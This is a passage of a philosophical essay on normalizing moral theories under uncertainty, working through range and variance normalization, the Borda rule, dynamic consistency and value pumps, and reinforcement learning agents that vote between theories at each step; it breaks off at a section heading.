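Range normalization goes back to the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories in Lockhart's 2000 book. The principle applies to each situation separately. As MacAskill and colleagues quote it, if a theory ranks all the available acts as equal, an agent treats them all as maximally right on that theory. Lockhart compared the principle to an election, where every qualified voter's ballot counts the same however strongly the voter feels about the candidates.

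Andrew Sepielli objected that the principle can't account for a situation mattering more on one theory than on another. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives an example in which someone can lie to avoid a slightly awkward moment. She has a credence of 1/3 in Kantian deontology, on which telling the truth is worth 10 and lying −100, and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, on which telling the truth is worth 1 and lying 2. If both theories use the same scale, which Baker grants for the sake of argument, telling the truth has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and lying has −32. Equalizing the ranges instead makes the Kantian gap of 110 count the same as the utilitarian gap of 1, so lying scores 2/3 and telling the truth 1/3.

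Normalization has the benefit of preventing fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes determines the agent's choices. Baker argues that it does so only by making the agent insensitive to stakes, and considers this insensitivity unacceptable.

Sepielli also objected that the principle yields inconsistent comparisons. The gap between two options may count equally on both theories in one situation but count for more on the first theory in another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that both objections assume there is a fact about how the theories compare. If there is none, no situation is more serious on one theory than on the other, and normalization is only a procedure for reaching a decision. This reply answers the charge that the principle misdescribes the theories. But an agent who uses the principle still acts on one exchange rate between the theories in the morning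 and another in the evening, and her choices together can be worse by every theory's standard.

Sepielli also objects that the principle is arbitrary, because it equalizes the best and the worst rather than, say, the best and the average. The economist Amartya Sen had made much the same objection to a similar rule for combining people's preferences. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and argue that equal variance is a better way to give theories equal influence. Suppose we plot a theory's values for two options as a point on a graph. If the point is on the diagonal, the theory ranks the options equally and has no influence on the choice. The theory's influence grows with the point's distance from the diagonal, which is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The same holds for any number of options, so equalizing variance puts every theory at the same distance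 from having no influence. This answers the objection about arbitrariness, but the variance still has to be calculated over some set of options.

### An option nobody wants

Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.55 in the partial view (T1) and 0.45 in the impartial view (T2), and she uses range normalization. She has a spare room for the winter, which she can offer to a friend who could also stay elsewhere, to a refugee family she has never met, or to a man who once swindled her friend and already has a flat.

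| Option | T1 (credence 0.55) | T2 (credence 0.45) | Score with all three options | Score without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the friend | 4 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B: the refugee family | 0 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| C: the swindler | −6 | 0 | 0 | – |

With all three options available, T1's values run from −6 to 4, so B is six tenths of the way up the scale. B is also at the top of T2's scale, so it scores 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.78. Without C, B is at the bottom of T1's scale and scores only 0.45.

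Removing C also changes the exchange rate between the theories. With C, a range of ten units on T1 counts the same as a range of three on T2, so one T2 unit is worth 3.33 T1 units. Without C, it is worth 1.33. B has higher expected choiceworthiness than A at any fixed rate above 1.63, and lower at any rate below that. Removing C moves the rate below this threshold, so the ranking of A and B reverses.

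Neither theory ranks C above anything else, and Alice would never choose it. C matters only because it stretches T1's scale, making the four units between A and B small by comparison. Oddly, T1 has less influence over the choice between A and B when C is available, even though T1 is the theory that condemns C. Any value below about −0.89 for the swindler on T1, not just −6, puts B ahead.

Now suppose the man wants an answer by noon, and Alice will choose between the friend and the family in the evening. At noon she considers all three options, decides on the family and turns the man down. In the evening A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.45, so she gives the room to her friend, although she has learned nothing new since noon. Her choice changed because the first step of her own plan removed C, and with it the comparison that had favoured B.

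If Alice foresees this, she knows at noon that she will choose A if she leaves the choice until evening. Suppose a housing charity offers to sign the room over to the family at once for a small fee. This binding option, B-minus, is worth −0.1 on T1 and 2.9 on T2. It scores about 0.76 on scales that include B, or about 0.77 if she leaves B out because she knows she won't choose it. Both figures are well above A's 0.55, so she signs. Yet both theories rank B above B-minus, and she could have had B without the fee by turning the man down and keeping to her decision. By paying to bind herself, she violates plan dominance.

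The evening switch to A does not violate it, because T1 ranks A above B. If Alice doesn't look ahead, she breaks her plan but does nothing that both theories rank below an alternative. But she is then open to a value pump. Suppose she has already promised the room to her friend. While the swindler is still asking, someone offers to move the promise to the family for a small fee, and she accepts. Once the swindler has withdrawn, she pays another fee to move it back. Her friend has the room again, as at the start, but Alice has paid two fees. If she looked ahead, she would refuse the first offer, but she would still pay the charity.

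Variance normalization leads to the same reversal. With all three options, B scores 0.73 and A scores 0.31. With only A and B, A scores 0.10 and B scores −0.10.

### Rankings have the same problem

The Borda rule ignores the sizes of gaps, so a terrible option can't stretch a scale. But where an option falls in each ranking still matters. Suppose the swindler would pay rent, which Alice would donate, so T2 now ranks the options B, C, A. T1 still ranks them A, B, C. Between A and B alone, A wins by 0.10 to −0.10, since T1 has slightly more credence. When C is added, B wins easily:

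| Option | Borda score on T1 | Borda score on T2 | Credence-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.90 |
| C | −2 | 0 | −1.10 |

T1 ranks C below both A and B, so the distance between A and B stays at two points. T2 ranks C between them, which doubles the distance to four points. So T2 gains influence over the choice between A and B just because it ranks C between them. Alice could again plan on B at noon, turn the man down and choose A in the evening.

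MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this effect in a hiring case. A manager has three applicants: a single mother with no other prospect of work, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young black man from a poor background who has other options. The manager has a credence of 0.3 in a virtue theory, which ranks them in that order, and 0.3 in a non-consequentialist theory, which ranks the graduate first, the young man second and the mother last. The remaining 0.4 is in a consequentialist theory, which ranks the young man first, the mother second and the graduate last. The Borda rule selects the young man, with a score of 0.2 against 0 for the mother and −0.2 for the graduate. If the mother withdraws, the rule selects the graduate instead, by 0.2 to −0.2, even though she would not have been hired anyway.

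This violates contraction consistency, the condition that removing options that were not among the best should leave the best ones unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues say it would be reasonable to reject their account for this reason, but they tentatively accept the violation. In their view, people mainly want the condition because it protects against money pumps and tactical voting. They doubt the force of money pumps, and they point out that a theory can't misreport its ranking as a voter can. Alice's payment to the charity is a further reason to want contraction consistency. As with Cantwell's tree, it doesn't depend on anyone exploiting her. (The "doomsday" trolley experiment of Ecoffet and Lehman raises the issue for a learning agent.)

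### Does it matter how finely Alice divides her options?

Some rules also give different verdicts when an agent lists the same options in more detail. MacAskill and colleagues take an example from Graham Oddie. Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five workers. She can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one worker, or push a large man in front of it. She has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism, which ranks switching first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has a credence of 0.3 in a simple Kantian theory, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two options joint second. Her remaining 0.3 is in a more sophisticated Kantian theory, which ranks doing nothing first, switching second and pushing last.

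With three options, the Borda rule selects switching, which scores 0.5, against 0.4 for doing nothing and −0.9 for pushing. Suppose Sophie then notices that she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with the same result. If she counts these as two options, doing nothing wins with 0.6, against 0.5 for each way of switching. Utilitarianism now ranks doing nothing below three options instead of two, but the two Kantian theories rank it above three, and together they have more credence than utilitarianism.

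In a decision tree, the verdict could therefore depend on when Sophie settles a trivial detail. If she first decides whether to switch and chooses a direction later, her first decision has three branches and she switches. If she must choose both at once, she does nothing.

Variance normalization has the same defect. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two identical versions raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so normalization shrinks the second theory's values relative to the first's, and the second theory loses influence. Range normalization avoids this problem because repeating a value doesn't change the highest or lowest value.

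Their solution is to give every option a size, or measure, with the measures adding up to 1. An option's Borda score on a theory is then the total measure of the options below it minus the total measure of those above it. If Sophie's three original options each have a measure of 1/3, switching scores 0.167 and doing nothing scores 0.133. Splitting the switching option into left and right also splits its measure, for example into two sixths, so the scores stay the same. For variance normalization, each option contributes to the variance in proportion to its measure.

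### Normalizing over every possible option

The measure also makes a more ambitious remedy possible. Alice could normalize over all possible options in all possible situations, rather than only the options in front of her. Following Sen, MacAskill and colleagues call such accounts broad and those that use only the available options narrow. Under a broad account with a fixed measure, variance normalization would give Alice the same exchange rate before and after she turned the swindler down. She would then maximize expected choiceworthiness at a constant rate, so she would have no reason to reverse her plan or pay the charity.

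Gustafsson explains that broad normalization fails without a measure. There seem to be infinitely many possible options, so most Borda scores would be infinity minus infinity. Total utilitarianism has no best possible option, since there could always be more well-being, so its range and variance are undefined.

Broad range normalization gives strange results even for theories with a best and a worst option. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in an absolutist one. The utilitarian theory's worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and the absolutist theory classes nearly all acts as either permissible or absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. She then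 must not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. Giving the theories equal variance instead reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because so many of its options are at the extremes.

A measure can handle many of the infinite cases. If infinitely many options fall below some act and have measures of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total measure is only 1/2. An unbounded theory can also have a finite variance if the measure of extreme options shrinks quickly enough as their values grow.

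Which measure Alice should use is less clear. According to Gustafsson, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed in a separate 2020 paper that it should be the agent's fundamental prior, meaning her credences over possible options before she had any evidence. Marcus Pivato objected in 2022 that they neither motivate nor justify such a measure. Suppose A, B and C, with the values in the first table, are the only possible options. If each has a measure of 1/3, equalizing the theories' variances makes one T2 unit worth 2.91 T1 units, and Alice chooses B whether or not C is available. If A and B have 0.49 each and C has 0.02, one T2 unit is worth 1.52 T1 units, and she always chooses A. Either measure keeps her consistent over time, but the choice of measure, which neither theory specifies, determines whether the family gets the room.

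Gustafsson presents a dilemma. If the measure follows Alice's current credences about which options are available, C's measure falls to zero when she turns the swindler down. The remaining measure is split evenly between A and B, so the rate falls to 1.33 and she switches to A as before. If the measure instead stays at her original prior, what she should do today depends on credences she held in the past, which Gustafsson finds as implausible as the privileged moment in resolute choice. This differs from the way everyone's present credences depend partly on their priors, because Alice's present credences also reflect what she has learned since, while the measure would stay the same whatever she learned.

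The measure also doesn't solve every problem with duplicates. When Alice divides an option, its measure divides too. But a new option may become available that has the same value as an existing one on every theory. Gustafsson points out that if she normalizes only over the available options, weighted by her prior, the new option adds its own weight and can change the variance. Suppose the friend, the family and the swindler have weights in the ratio 49 to 49 to 2. The rate is then 1.52, and Alice gives the friend the room. If a second swindler, just as bad and with the same weight as the first, also asks for the room, the rate rises to 1.67 and she gives it to the family.

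This counts against the position in *Moral Uncertainty*, which adopts the measure but tentatively prefers narrow accounts. One of its reasons is practical. Alice can list the options in front of her, but she has hardly any idea where they would fall among all conceivable ones. A broad account avoids the newcomer problem, because the second swindler was always among the possible options, but Alice would then need a measure over everything that anyone could do. She could compromise by normalizing over the plans available at the start and keeping that scale later, but this violates separability.

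### Credences that depend on the context

So far in this section, Alice's credences have stayed the same. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let credences vary with the situation and even with the action. They worry that people usually give their views on moral theories in simplified test cases, whereas a machine has to act in messier conditions. In their model, a theory's credence represents the share of people who want it used. If a machine has no time to predict consequences properly, it should give less weight to a theory that relies on such predictions.

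Adding an option can also change a theory's influence. Szabo and Modgil describe a self-driving car in a tunnel that must either hit three pedestrians or swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger. People in a simulation judge that it should swerve. In a wider tunnel, the car could also slide along the wall, at the risk of seriously injuring one pedestrian and perhaps hurting the passenger. Utilitarianism still recommends swerving sharply into the wall in their example, but they suggest that sacrificing the passenger is now more than morality requires, and that this should lower the credence in utilitarianism's recommendation.

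To adjust the credences, a machine rates how well each theory can evaluate each action in the circumstances, with a number above 0 and up to 1. It multiplies its original credences by these ratings and rescales them so that they sum to 1, separately for each action. (In a second version, it takes the smallest of the original credence and the ratings instead of their product.)

The main example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. The robot can save scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Its original credence is 0.6 in act utilitarianism, under which it would judge each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, under which it would follow established rules where they exist and calculate consequences otherwise. Because the robot has little computing power, every prediction of consequences is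 rated 0.1. Only the two-level theory's evaluation of the right room is rated 1, because it relies on a simple rule about saving lives.

| Theory | Left room: adjusted credence | Left room: value | Right room: adjusted credence | Right room: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

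The robot goes right, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that this violation can occur whenever the context can change the credences in any way at all and the aggregation rule is sufficiently responsive to them. Expected choiceworthiness, with either of their two adjustments, meets these conditions.

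Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, a university admits women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall, because women apply more often to departments that are hard to get into. The theories correspond to the departments. Most of the weight for the left room falls on act utilitarianism, which gives both rooms low numbers, while most of the weight for the right room falls on the two-level theory, which gives both rooms high numbers.

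One weakness of the comparison is that an admission rate has a natural zero, while choiceworthiness usually doesn't. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's values preserves its ranking of the rooms and the gap between them. With ordinary credences, this would lower both rooms' scores equally and leave the robot's choice unchanged. With the adjusted credences, the left room now scores 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. The model therefore needs a way to compare the theories' absolute levels as well as their units, so that 3 on one theory really is higher than 1 on the other.

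It is also debatable whether the robot's credences should change at all. The robot is uncertain about a fact, namely how long the blockade will last. It could represent this by reducing the expected value of saving the insulin on each theory, while keeping the same moral credences for both rooms. Expected choiceworthiness would then satisfy weak Pareto. Szabo and Modgil could answer that people may want a theory used less when its predictions are unreliable. But the credences would then measure how useful a theory is in practice rather than the degree of belief that it is correct.

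The paper covers only single choices, so this extension to plans is an inference from its model. Suppose the robot makes its plan at the hospital entrance using the original credences, and adjusts them only when it reaches the rooms. At the entrance, the left room scores 2.2 and the right room 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so it plans to go left. At the rooms, the right room scores 2.61 and it goes right. If it knew in advance that its computing power would be limited, it learned nothing on the way that could justify the change.

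This reversal is worse than Alice's. When she gave the room to her friend instead of the family, the change was at least an improvement according to the partial view, but going right is worse than going left according to both of the robot's theories. A robot that foresaw the reversal would also accept a loss to prevent it. Locking in the left room at the entrance, at a loss of 0.1 on each theory, would score 2.1, well above the 1.2 it would otherwise expect. Alternatively, the robot could apply the adjusted credences from the start. It would then be dynamically consistent, because it would plan to go right and keep to that plan, but the plan would still be worse than going left according to both theories.

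## What happens when a learning agent puts every step to a vote?

Alice's trees were small enough to work through on paper. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without a tree and has to discover which actions lead to good results later. In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman built reinforcement learning agents that divide their credence between two moral theories and hold a vote between the theories at every step. This early implementation used simple agents and small experiments, but one can trace the failures through the arithmetic, and most of the causes would be present in a larger agent too.

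### Long-run value depends on who acts next

A learning agent has to consider more than an action's immediate reward. A chess program that sacrifices its queen loses material, but the move is good if it leads to a win. So for each action in each state, the agent estimates a Q-value, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy.

To represent several moral theories, Ecoffet and Lehman replace the reward with one choiceworthiness function per theory, which scores every move from one state to the next. Each theory *i* then has its own Q-values:

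Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected sum of theory *i*'s choiceworthiness if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its actual policy.

Designers can make later choiceworthiness count for less, but these experiments count it in full.

An agent with a single reward can assume that its later actions will serve that reward too, but when an agent combines several theories, its later actions depend on later votes. Suppose the agent is considering a lie that would let it save five people. On utilitarian grounds, the lie is useful only if the agent then carries out the rescue, and other theories may outweigh utilitarianism by then. The definition therefore refers to the agent's actual policy, which is the compromise that results from all the votes. Using the actual policy is the learning agent's counterpart to sophisticated choice.

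### How the agent votes

In variance voting, the agent gives each action the score

V(s, a) = Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) ÷ √(σᵢ² + ε)

and takes the action with the highest score. Cᵢ is the credence in theory *i*, and μᵢ(s) is the average of that theory's Q-values over the actions available in state *s*. The constant ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero if a theory ranks all actions equally everywhere.

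The remaining term, σᵢ², is a variance, but it covers more than the current options. The agent calculates the variance of a theory's Q-values across the *k* actions in each state, then averages the results over the states it visits under its policy:

σᵢ² = average over visited states *s* of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))².

Ecoffet and Lehman derive this formula from a scheme in which theories spend a limited budget of votes. They make the strong assumption that the sequence of states is fixed.

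The tests take place in gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. A trolley rolls towards X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley hits a single bystander instead. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harms that the agent causes.

For each training episode, the program drew a value of X between 1 and 10 and a pair of credences, which stayed fixed throughout the episode. The trained networks take the credences as an input, so a designer can change them later without retraining. The researchers trained each variant once, for 10 million steps, then ran one episode for every combination of 300 credence settings and 300 values of X and plotted what the agent did. Where training was unstable, they chose by eye the most representative of 20 such plots from the run.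 The plots are therefore better evidence of broad patterns than of exact thresholds.

In the basic problem, the agent needed less credence in utilitarianism to use the switch when more people were on the track. This is because a single average covers episodes with every value of X, so a large gap counts for more than a small one. If each choice were normalized separately, a choice between two options would depend on credence alone, as in Case Two, whether two lives or ten were at stake.

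The agent could also compromise. In another version, its options were to push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism ranks pushing first and deontology ranks doing nothing first, but the agent often diverted the trolley when its credences in the two theories were similar.

### Lying to the guard for nothing

In the guard problem, the agent can save the people on the track only by pushing the large man, and it has to lie to a guard to reach him. The lie itself is morally neutral under the utilitarian theory, while under the deontological theory it is wrong, though much less wrong than pushing.

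Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories' estimates with ordinary Q-learning and found that, for many combinations of credences and stakes, the agent lied and then didn't push. This makes no sense, because doing nothing would have been better according to deontology and just as good according to utilitarianism. Lying and then pushing would also have been better according to utilitarianism.

This does not violate plan dominance, because no single alternative is better on both theories. It would if the lie were even slightly bad according to utilitarianism, for example because the guard would be upset to discover it.

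The cause is that Q-learning updates each theory's estimate after every step as if the next action will be the best one by that theory's standard. Suppose five people are on the track. Utilitarianism assigns −1 if the man is harmed and −5 if the five are, and deontology assigns −1 to the lie and −4 to the push. The agent has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology, and uses a one-to-one exchange rate between them.

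| First step | Utilitarian estimate | Deontological estimate | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, as Q-learning estimates it | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Lie, given what the agent will really do next | −5 | −1 | −2.6 |
| Don't lie | −5 | 0 | −2.0 |

Q-learning favours the lie, which scores −1.0, over not lying, which scores −2.0. Once the agent has lied, pushing scores 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−4) = −2.8, while refraining scores 0.4 × (−5) = −2.0. The agent therefore refrains, so the lie achieves nothing.

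The vote for the first step adds together the best parts of two incompatible plans, so its score of −1.0 doesn't describe any plan the agent could carry out. The utilitarian estimate is based on the agent pushing the man, and the deontological estimate is based on the agent not pushing him. When Alice chose naively, she at least had one plan in mind, even if she later abandoned it.

With these figures, a Q-learning agent lies without pushing whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between 0.2 and 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.56, it makes a different mistake by lying and pushing when doing nothing has a higher weighted sum. This happens because its deontological estimate for lying is wrongly based on not pushing afterward.

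Ecoffet and Lehman call this the illusion of control, a term from research on systems with several learning agents. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had studied the underlying problem in agents made up of subagents, each with its own reward. An arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values and picks the action with the highest total. They found that the combined agent behaves suboptimally if the subagents learn with Q-learning, but reaches a globally optimal policy with Sarsa.

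Sarsa is short for state, action, reward, state, action. It updates an estimate using the next action that the agent actually takes:

new target for Qᵢ(s, a) = Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ × Qᵢ(s′, a′),

where *s′* is the next state, *a′* is the action the agent takes there, and γᵢ is the discount factor. Q-learning would replace the last term with the highest Q-value that theory *i* gives any action in *s′*. As Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, explain, Sarsa suits agents built from modules because no module has direct control over what the agent does.

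With Sarsa, the utilitarian estimate for the lie falls to −5 if the agent won't push, and the agent in the illustration doesn't lie. In the experiment, the pointless lie almost disappeared. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the remaining cases to unstable training, since votes near the boundary between two outcomes have to be very precise.

An agent can take a pointless sequence of actions only because it wrongly predicts its own later choices. This happened in the illustration even though the agent's options, credences and exchange rate never changed unexpectedly, so it doesn't require the shifting influence that caused Alice's reversals.

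### When the vote amounts to one reward

Suppose now that training has finished and the variances no longer change. Each theory then has a constant weight,

wᵢ = Cᵢ ÷ √(σᵢ² + ε),

and the agent always takes the action with the highest Σᵢ wᵢ × Qᵢ(s, a). The averages μᵢ(s) drop out, because they lower the score of every action in a state equally. By Russell and Zimdars' result, learning the theories' Q-values separately with Sarsa is then equivalent to training an ordinary Sarsa agent on a single reward, the weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness. In other words, the agent maximizes expected choiceworthiness at an exchange rate that it found during training.

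This has consequences beyond what Ecoffet and Lehman claim. They show that once its learning has converged, the agent never takes an action if another action in the same state is at least as good on every theory and better on one. That result alone would not have stopped Alice from paying £1 to lock her arrangement. She expected to switch to dinner if she didn't pay, so she was comparing 7.5 and 19 on the two theories if she paid with 10 and 0 if she didn't, and neither option was better on both.

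Constant weights give a stronger guarantee. If the agent maximizes the weighted sum, no other policy can be better on every theory, because that policy would have a higher sum. The agent also has no reason to abandon its policy midway, because a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards from the start is still best from any later state it reaches.

The equivalence requires that the theories discount the future equally, as they do in these experiments, and that the agent adds their verdicts together. For a single choice, *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) proposes taking the action with the highest credence-weighted median instead, so that a theory with little credence can't dominate by assigning enormous values. If an agent took a median of Q-values at every step, there would generally be no single reward that reproduces its choices, since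 the median of several sums can differ from the sum of the medians.

Adding up values still requires a way to set the weights. Simpkins and Isbell show the difficulty with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. A separate module learns each task, and the agent adds up the modules' Q-values. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if someone else had written that module, the rabbit's performance fell.

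Their solution is an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each state, using its own reward for eating and staying alive. This agent performed equally well after the change of scale. Its designers can write such a reward because they know what they want the rabbit to achieve overall. For moral theories, the arbitrator's reward would have to specify what matters morally, and the theories disagree about that. Variance voting needs no such reward because it derives the weights from the theories' own numbers and the states the agent visits.

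### Which states set the scale?

The averaging also prevents the reversal in Alice's spare-room case. Suppose she votes as these agents do, and her current policy is to turn the swindler down at noon and choose the refugee family over her friend in the evening. On T1, the partial view, her two actions are worth −6 and 0 at noon and 4 and 0 in the evening. The variances are 9 and 4, which average 6.5. On T2, the impartial view, the actions are worth 0 and 3 both times, so the average variance is 2.25.

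One T2 unit then counts as √6.5 ÷ √2.25 = 1.70 T1 units. The vote favours the family over the friend when this rate is above 1.63, so in the evening Alice gives the family the room as planned. She also has no reason to pay the charity to bind her, because she can rely on her own later choice. A policy of choosing the friend would not last through training, because under it the rate would be 3.59, which favours the family.

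Alice keeps to her plan in the evening only because she keeps the same weights, which still take noon into account. An option she can no longer take therefore affects her decision, which violates separability. In effect, how often she visits each state serves as the measure over options that MacAskill and colleagues needed for broad normalization. But this measure comes from her own policy, and it still includes past states.

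The choice of states matters even more when credences change. In Case Two, if the average covers both nodes, each theory has a variance of 1.25, so the exchange rate is one to one. Going up at *a* gains one partial unit and loses three impartial units, so it scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 relative to going down. Alice therefore goes down at *a*, goes down again at *b*, and avoids the dominated plan.

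However, the agents in the experiment learn a separate variance estimate for each setting of the credences. This causes no trouble when the program draws credences independently of the situation, since every setting occurs in every kind of situation. In Case Two, the news links Alice's credences to her situation. She has 0.6 credence in the partial view only at *a*, and 0.4 only at *b*. If she learned her variance estimates from Case Two, the estimate for each setting would cover a single node. One partial unit would again count as much as three impartial units at *a*, and she would go up at both nodes. So the same algorithm can avoid the dominated plan or follow it, depending on how her credences varied during training.

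Ecoffet and Lehman did not test anything like this. They keep the agent's credences fixed within an episode and suggest an agent that revises its own credences as future work.

### The doomsday button

Averaging over visited states does not stop an unwanted option from affecting the vote. In the doomsday problem, the agent faces the original trolley but can also trigger an event that harms a large number of people. Both theories rank this last:

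| Theory | Trolley hits one | Trolley hits X | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent never triggers the event, but the event's presence changes many of the agent's other decisions. In many combinations of credences and stakes where the agent used the switch before, it now does nothing, as deontology recommends. This happens because both theories' variances rise, but utilitarianism's rises more, so its preference for saving the people on the track gets less weight.

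A rough calculation can treat the whole problem as one choice, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10. Adding the doomsday option then raises the standard deviations used for normalization from about 2.6 to about 140 for utilitarianism, and from about 0.5 to about 4.5 for deontology. One utilitarian unit therefore loses about five-sixths of its value relative to a deontological unit. With ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to use the switch rises from 0.37 to 0.78.

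One could delete any option that is worse than another on every theory before calculating the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this works here but not in general, because the doomsday option would have to stay if the agent had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favoured it. They also mention counting only the actions that the current policy takes, but leave this to future work.

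In a sequence of choices, the effect also depends on the agent's route. A Q-value gives the value of taking one action and then following the agent's usual policy, so a step towards the button adds no −300 if the agent would then turn back. The event affects the variance only in states where a single action would trigger it. If the button were two squares away from the agent's usual path, it would not influence the vote, even though the agent could still reach it. The agent's route therefore partly determines the exchange rate, which in turn affects the route.

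### A vote that never settles

This circularity can prevent the weights from settling. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example with two theories, each with a credence of 0.5. From the starting state s₀, action a₀ leads to state s₁ and is worth 0 in the long run on Theory 1 and 100 on Theory 2. Action a₁ leads to s₂ and is worth 100 in the long run on Theory 1 and 0 on Theory 2. The theories agree about what to do in both later states.

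At s₀, each theory's Q-values have a variance of 2,500. Suppose the agent's policy is to take a₀, so that it visits s₀ and s₁ equally often and never visits s₂. The variances at s₁ are 4 on Theory 1 and 100 on Theory 2. Averaging gives

σ₁² = (2,500 + 4) ÷ 2 = 1,252 and σ₂² = (2,500 + 100) ÷ 2 = 1,300.

Theory 1 has the smaller variance, so its preference at s₀ counts for slightly more. The score is about −0.013 for a₀ and 0.013 for a₁, and the agent switches to a₁. It now visits s₂, where Theory 2 has the smaller variance. Theory 2's preference then counts for more, so the agent switches back to a₀, and the cycle continues.

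How strongly each theory favours an action they both support determines the disputed choice at s₀. When Theory 2 wins the vote, the agent goes to the state where the agreed decision has higher stakes under Theory 2. This raises Theory 2's variance and reduces its influence on the next vote.

The cycling doesn't necessarily leave the agent worse off, since neither route is better than the other on both theories. But suppose that changing route between episodes loses the agent half a unit on each theory, and that the agent updates its variances after every episode. The vote still narrowly favours changing, so the agent alternates and takes the loss each time. Over 100 episodes, it would do better on both theories by taking one route 50 times and then the other 50 times, because it would change route only once. The agent is value-pumped even though it has no new evidence and its credences haven't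 changed, because each update to its variances is enough to make it switch.

The proposed solution is a stochastic policy. If the agent takes a₀ half the time and a₁ the other half, both theories have an average variance of 1,276, the vote is tied, and the weights stop changing. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm, Variance-PG, that could learn such a policy by gradually adjusting each action's probability in proportion to its vote. They hypothesize that with perfect training it would always reach a stable result, but they did not test it. In all their trolley experiments, the variances settled without it.

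### Later systems

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) describe a planner that compares whole policies from the starting state rather than voting at each step. It can rank the theories by priority instead of giving them credences. They remark that most existing machine ethics systems choose whichever action is preferable at the moment without considering later decisions.

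Systems based on language models mostly work with single judgements. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained one model each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, divided each model's scores by their standard deviation, and combined the results with equal weights. They calculated the deviations from only the actions under consideration because a representative set of actions, which would be ideal, is hard to select. An agent that used this method at every step of a longer task could reverse its plans as Alice did.

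Two papers from 2025 address related problems. *MoralReason* describes language-model agents that learn to apply a particular ethical framework to unfamiliar situations, using a dataset based on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. The aim is to follow one framework consistently, not to combine several. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* combines verdicts from different language models, rather than from different moral theories, and weights each model by its estimated reliability.

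None of these projects was designed to test whether an agent that combines moral theories keeps to its own plans, and no such test has turned up in the 2025 and 2026 literature. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral alignment in sequential decisions, might provide a setting for one. A useful test would remove an option or change the agent's credences partway through an episode, then check whether the agent still did what its earlier policy specified for that situation. It would also need to offer the agent a way to bind itself by giving something up, because an agent can keep to every plan it makes and still make sacrifices for an outcome it could have had without them.

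In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out that researchers increasingly build moral goals into a reward function, but that it is often unclear what would make the resulting behaviour moral. They argue that the answer must depend on the moral status of some combination of the agent's states, actions, rewards, learning algorithm and policy. The guard problem shows why looking at actions and rewards alone would not be enough. The Q-learning and Sarsa agents had the same theories, rewards and available actions, but only the Q-learning agent regularly told a lie that neither theory gave it reason to tell unless it was going to push the man.

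## Does a fixed exchange rate between theories solve the problem?

Alice ran into trouble under range normalization because the implied exchange rate kept changing. The obvious remedy is to choose a rate once and keep it. Gustafsson points out that an agent who maximizes expected choiceworthiness at constant rates satisfies plan dominance and separability. The learning agents with settled weights had a similar guarantee, but their credences never changed during an episode. The proof below also covers an agent whose credences change.

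### Why a constant rate keeps the agent to her plan

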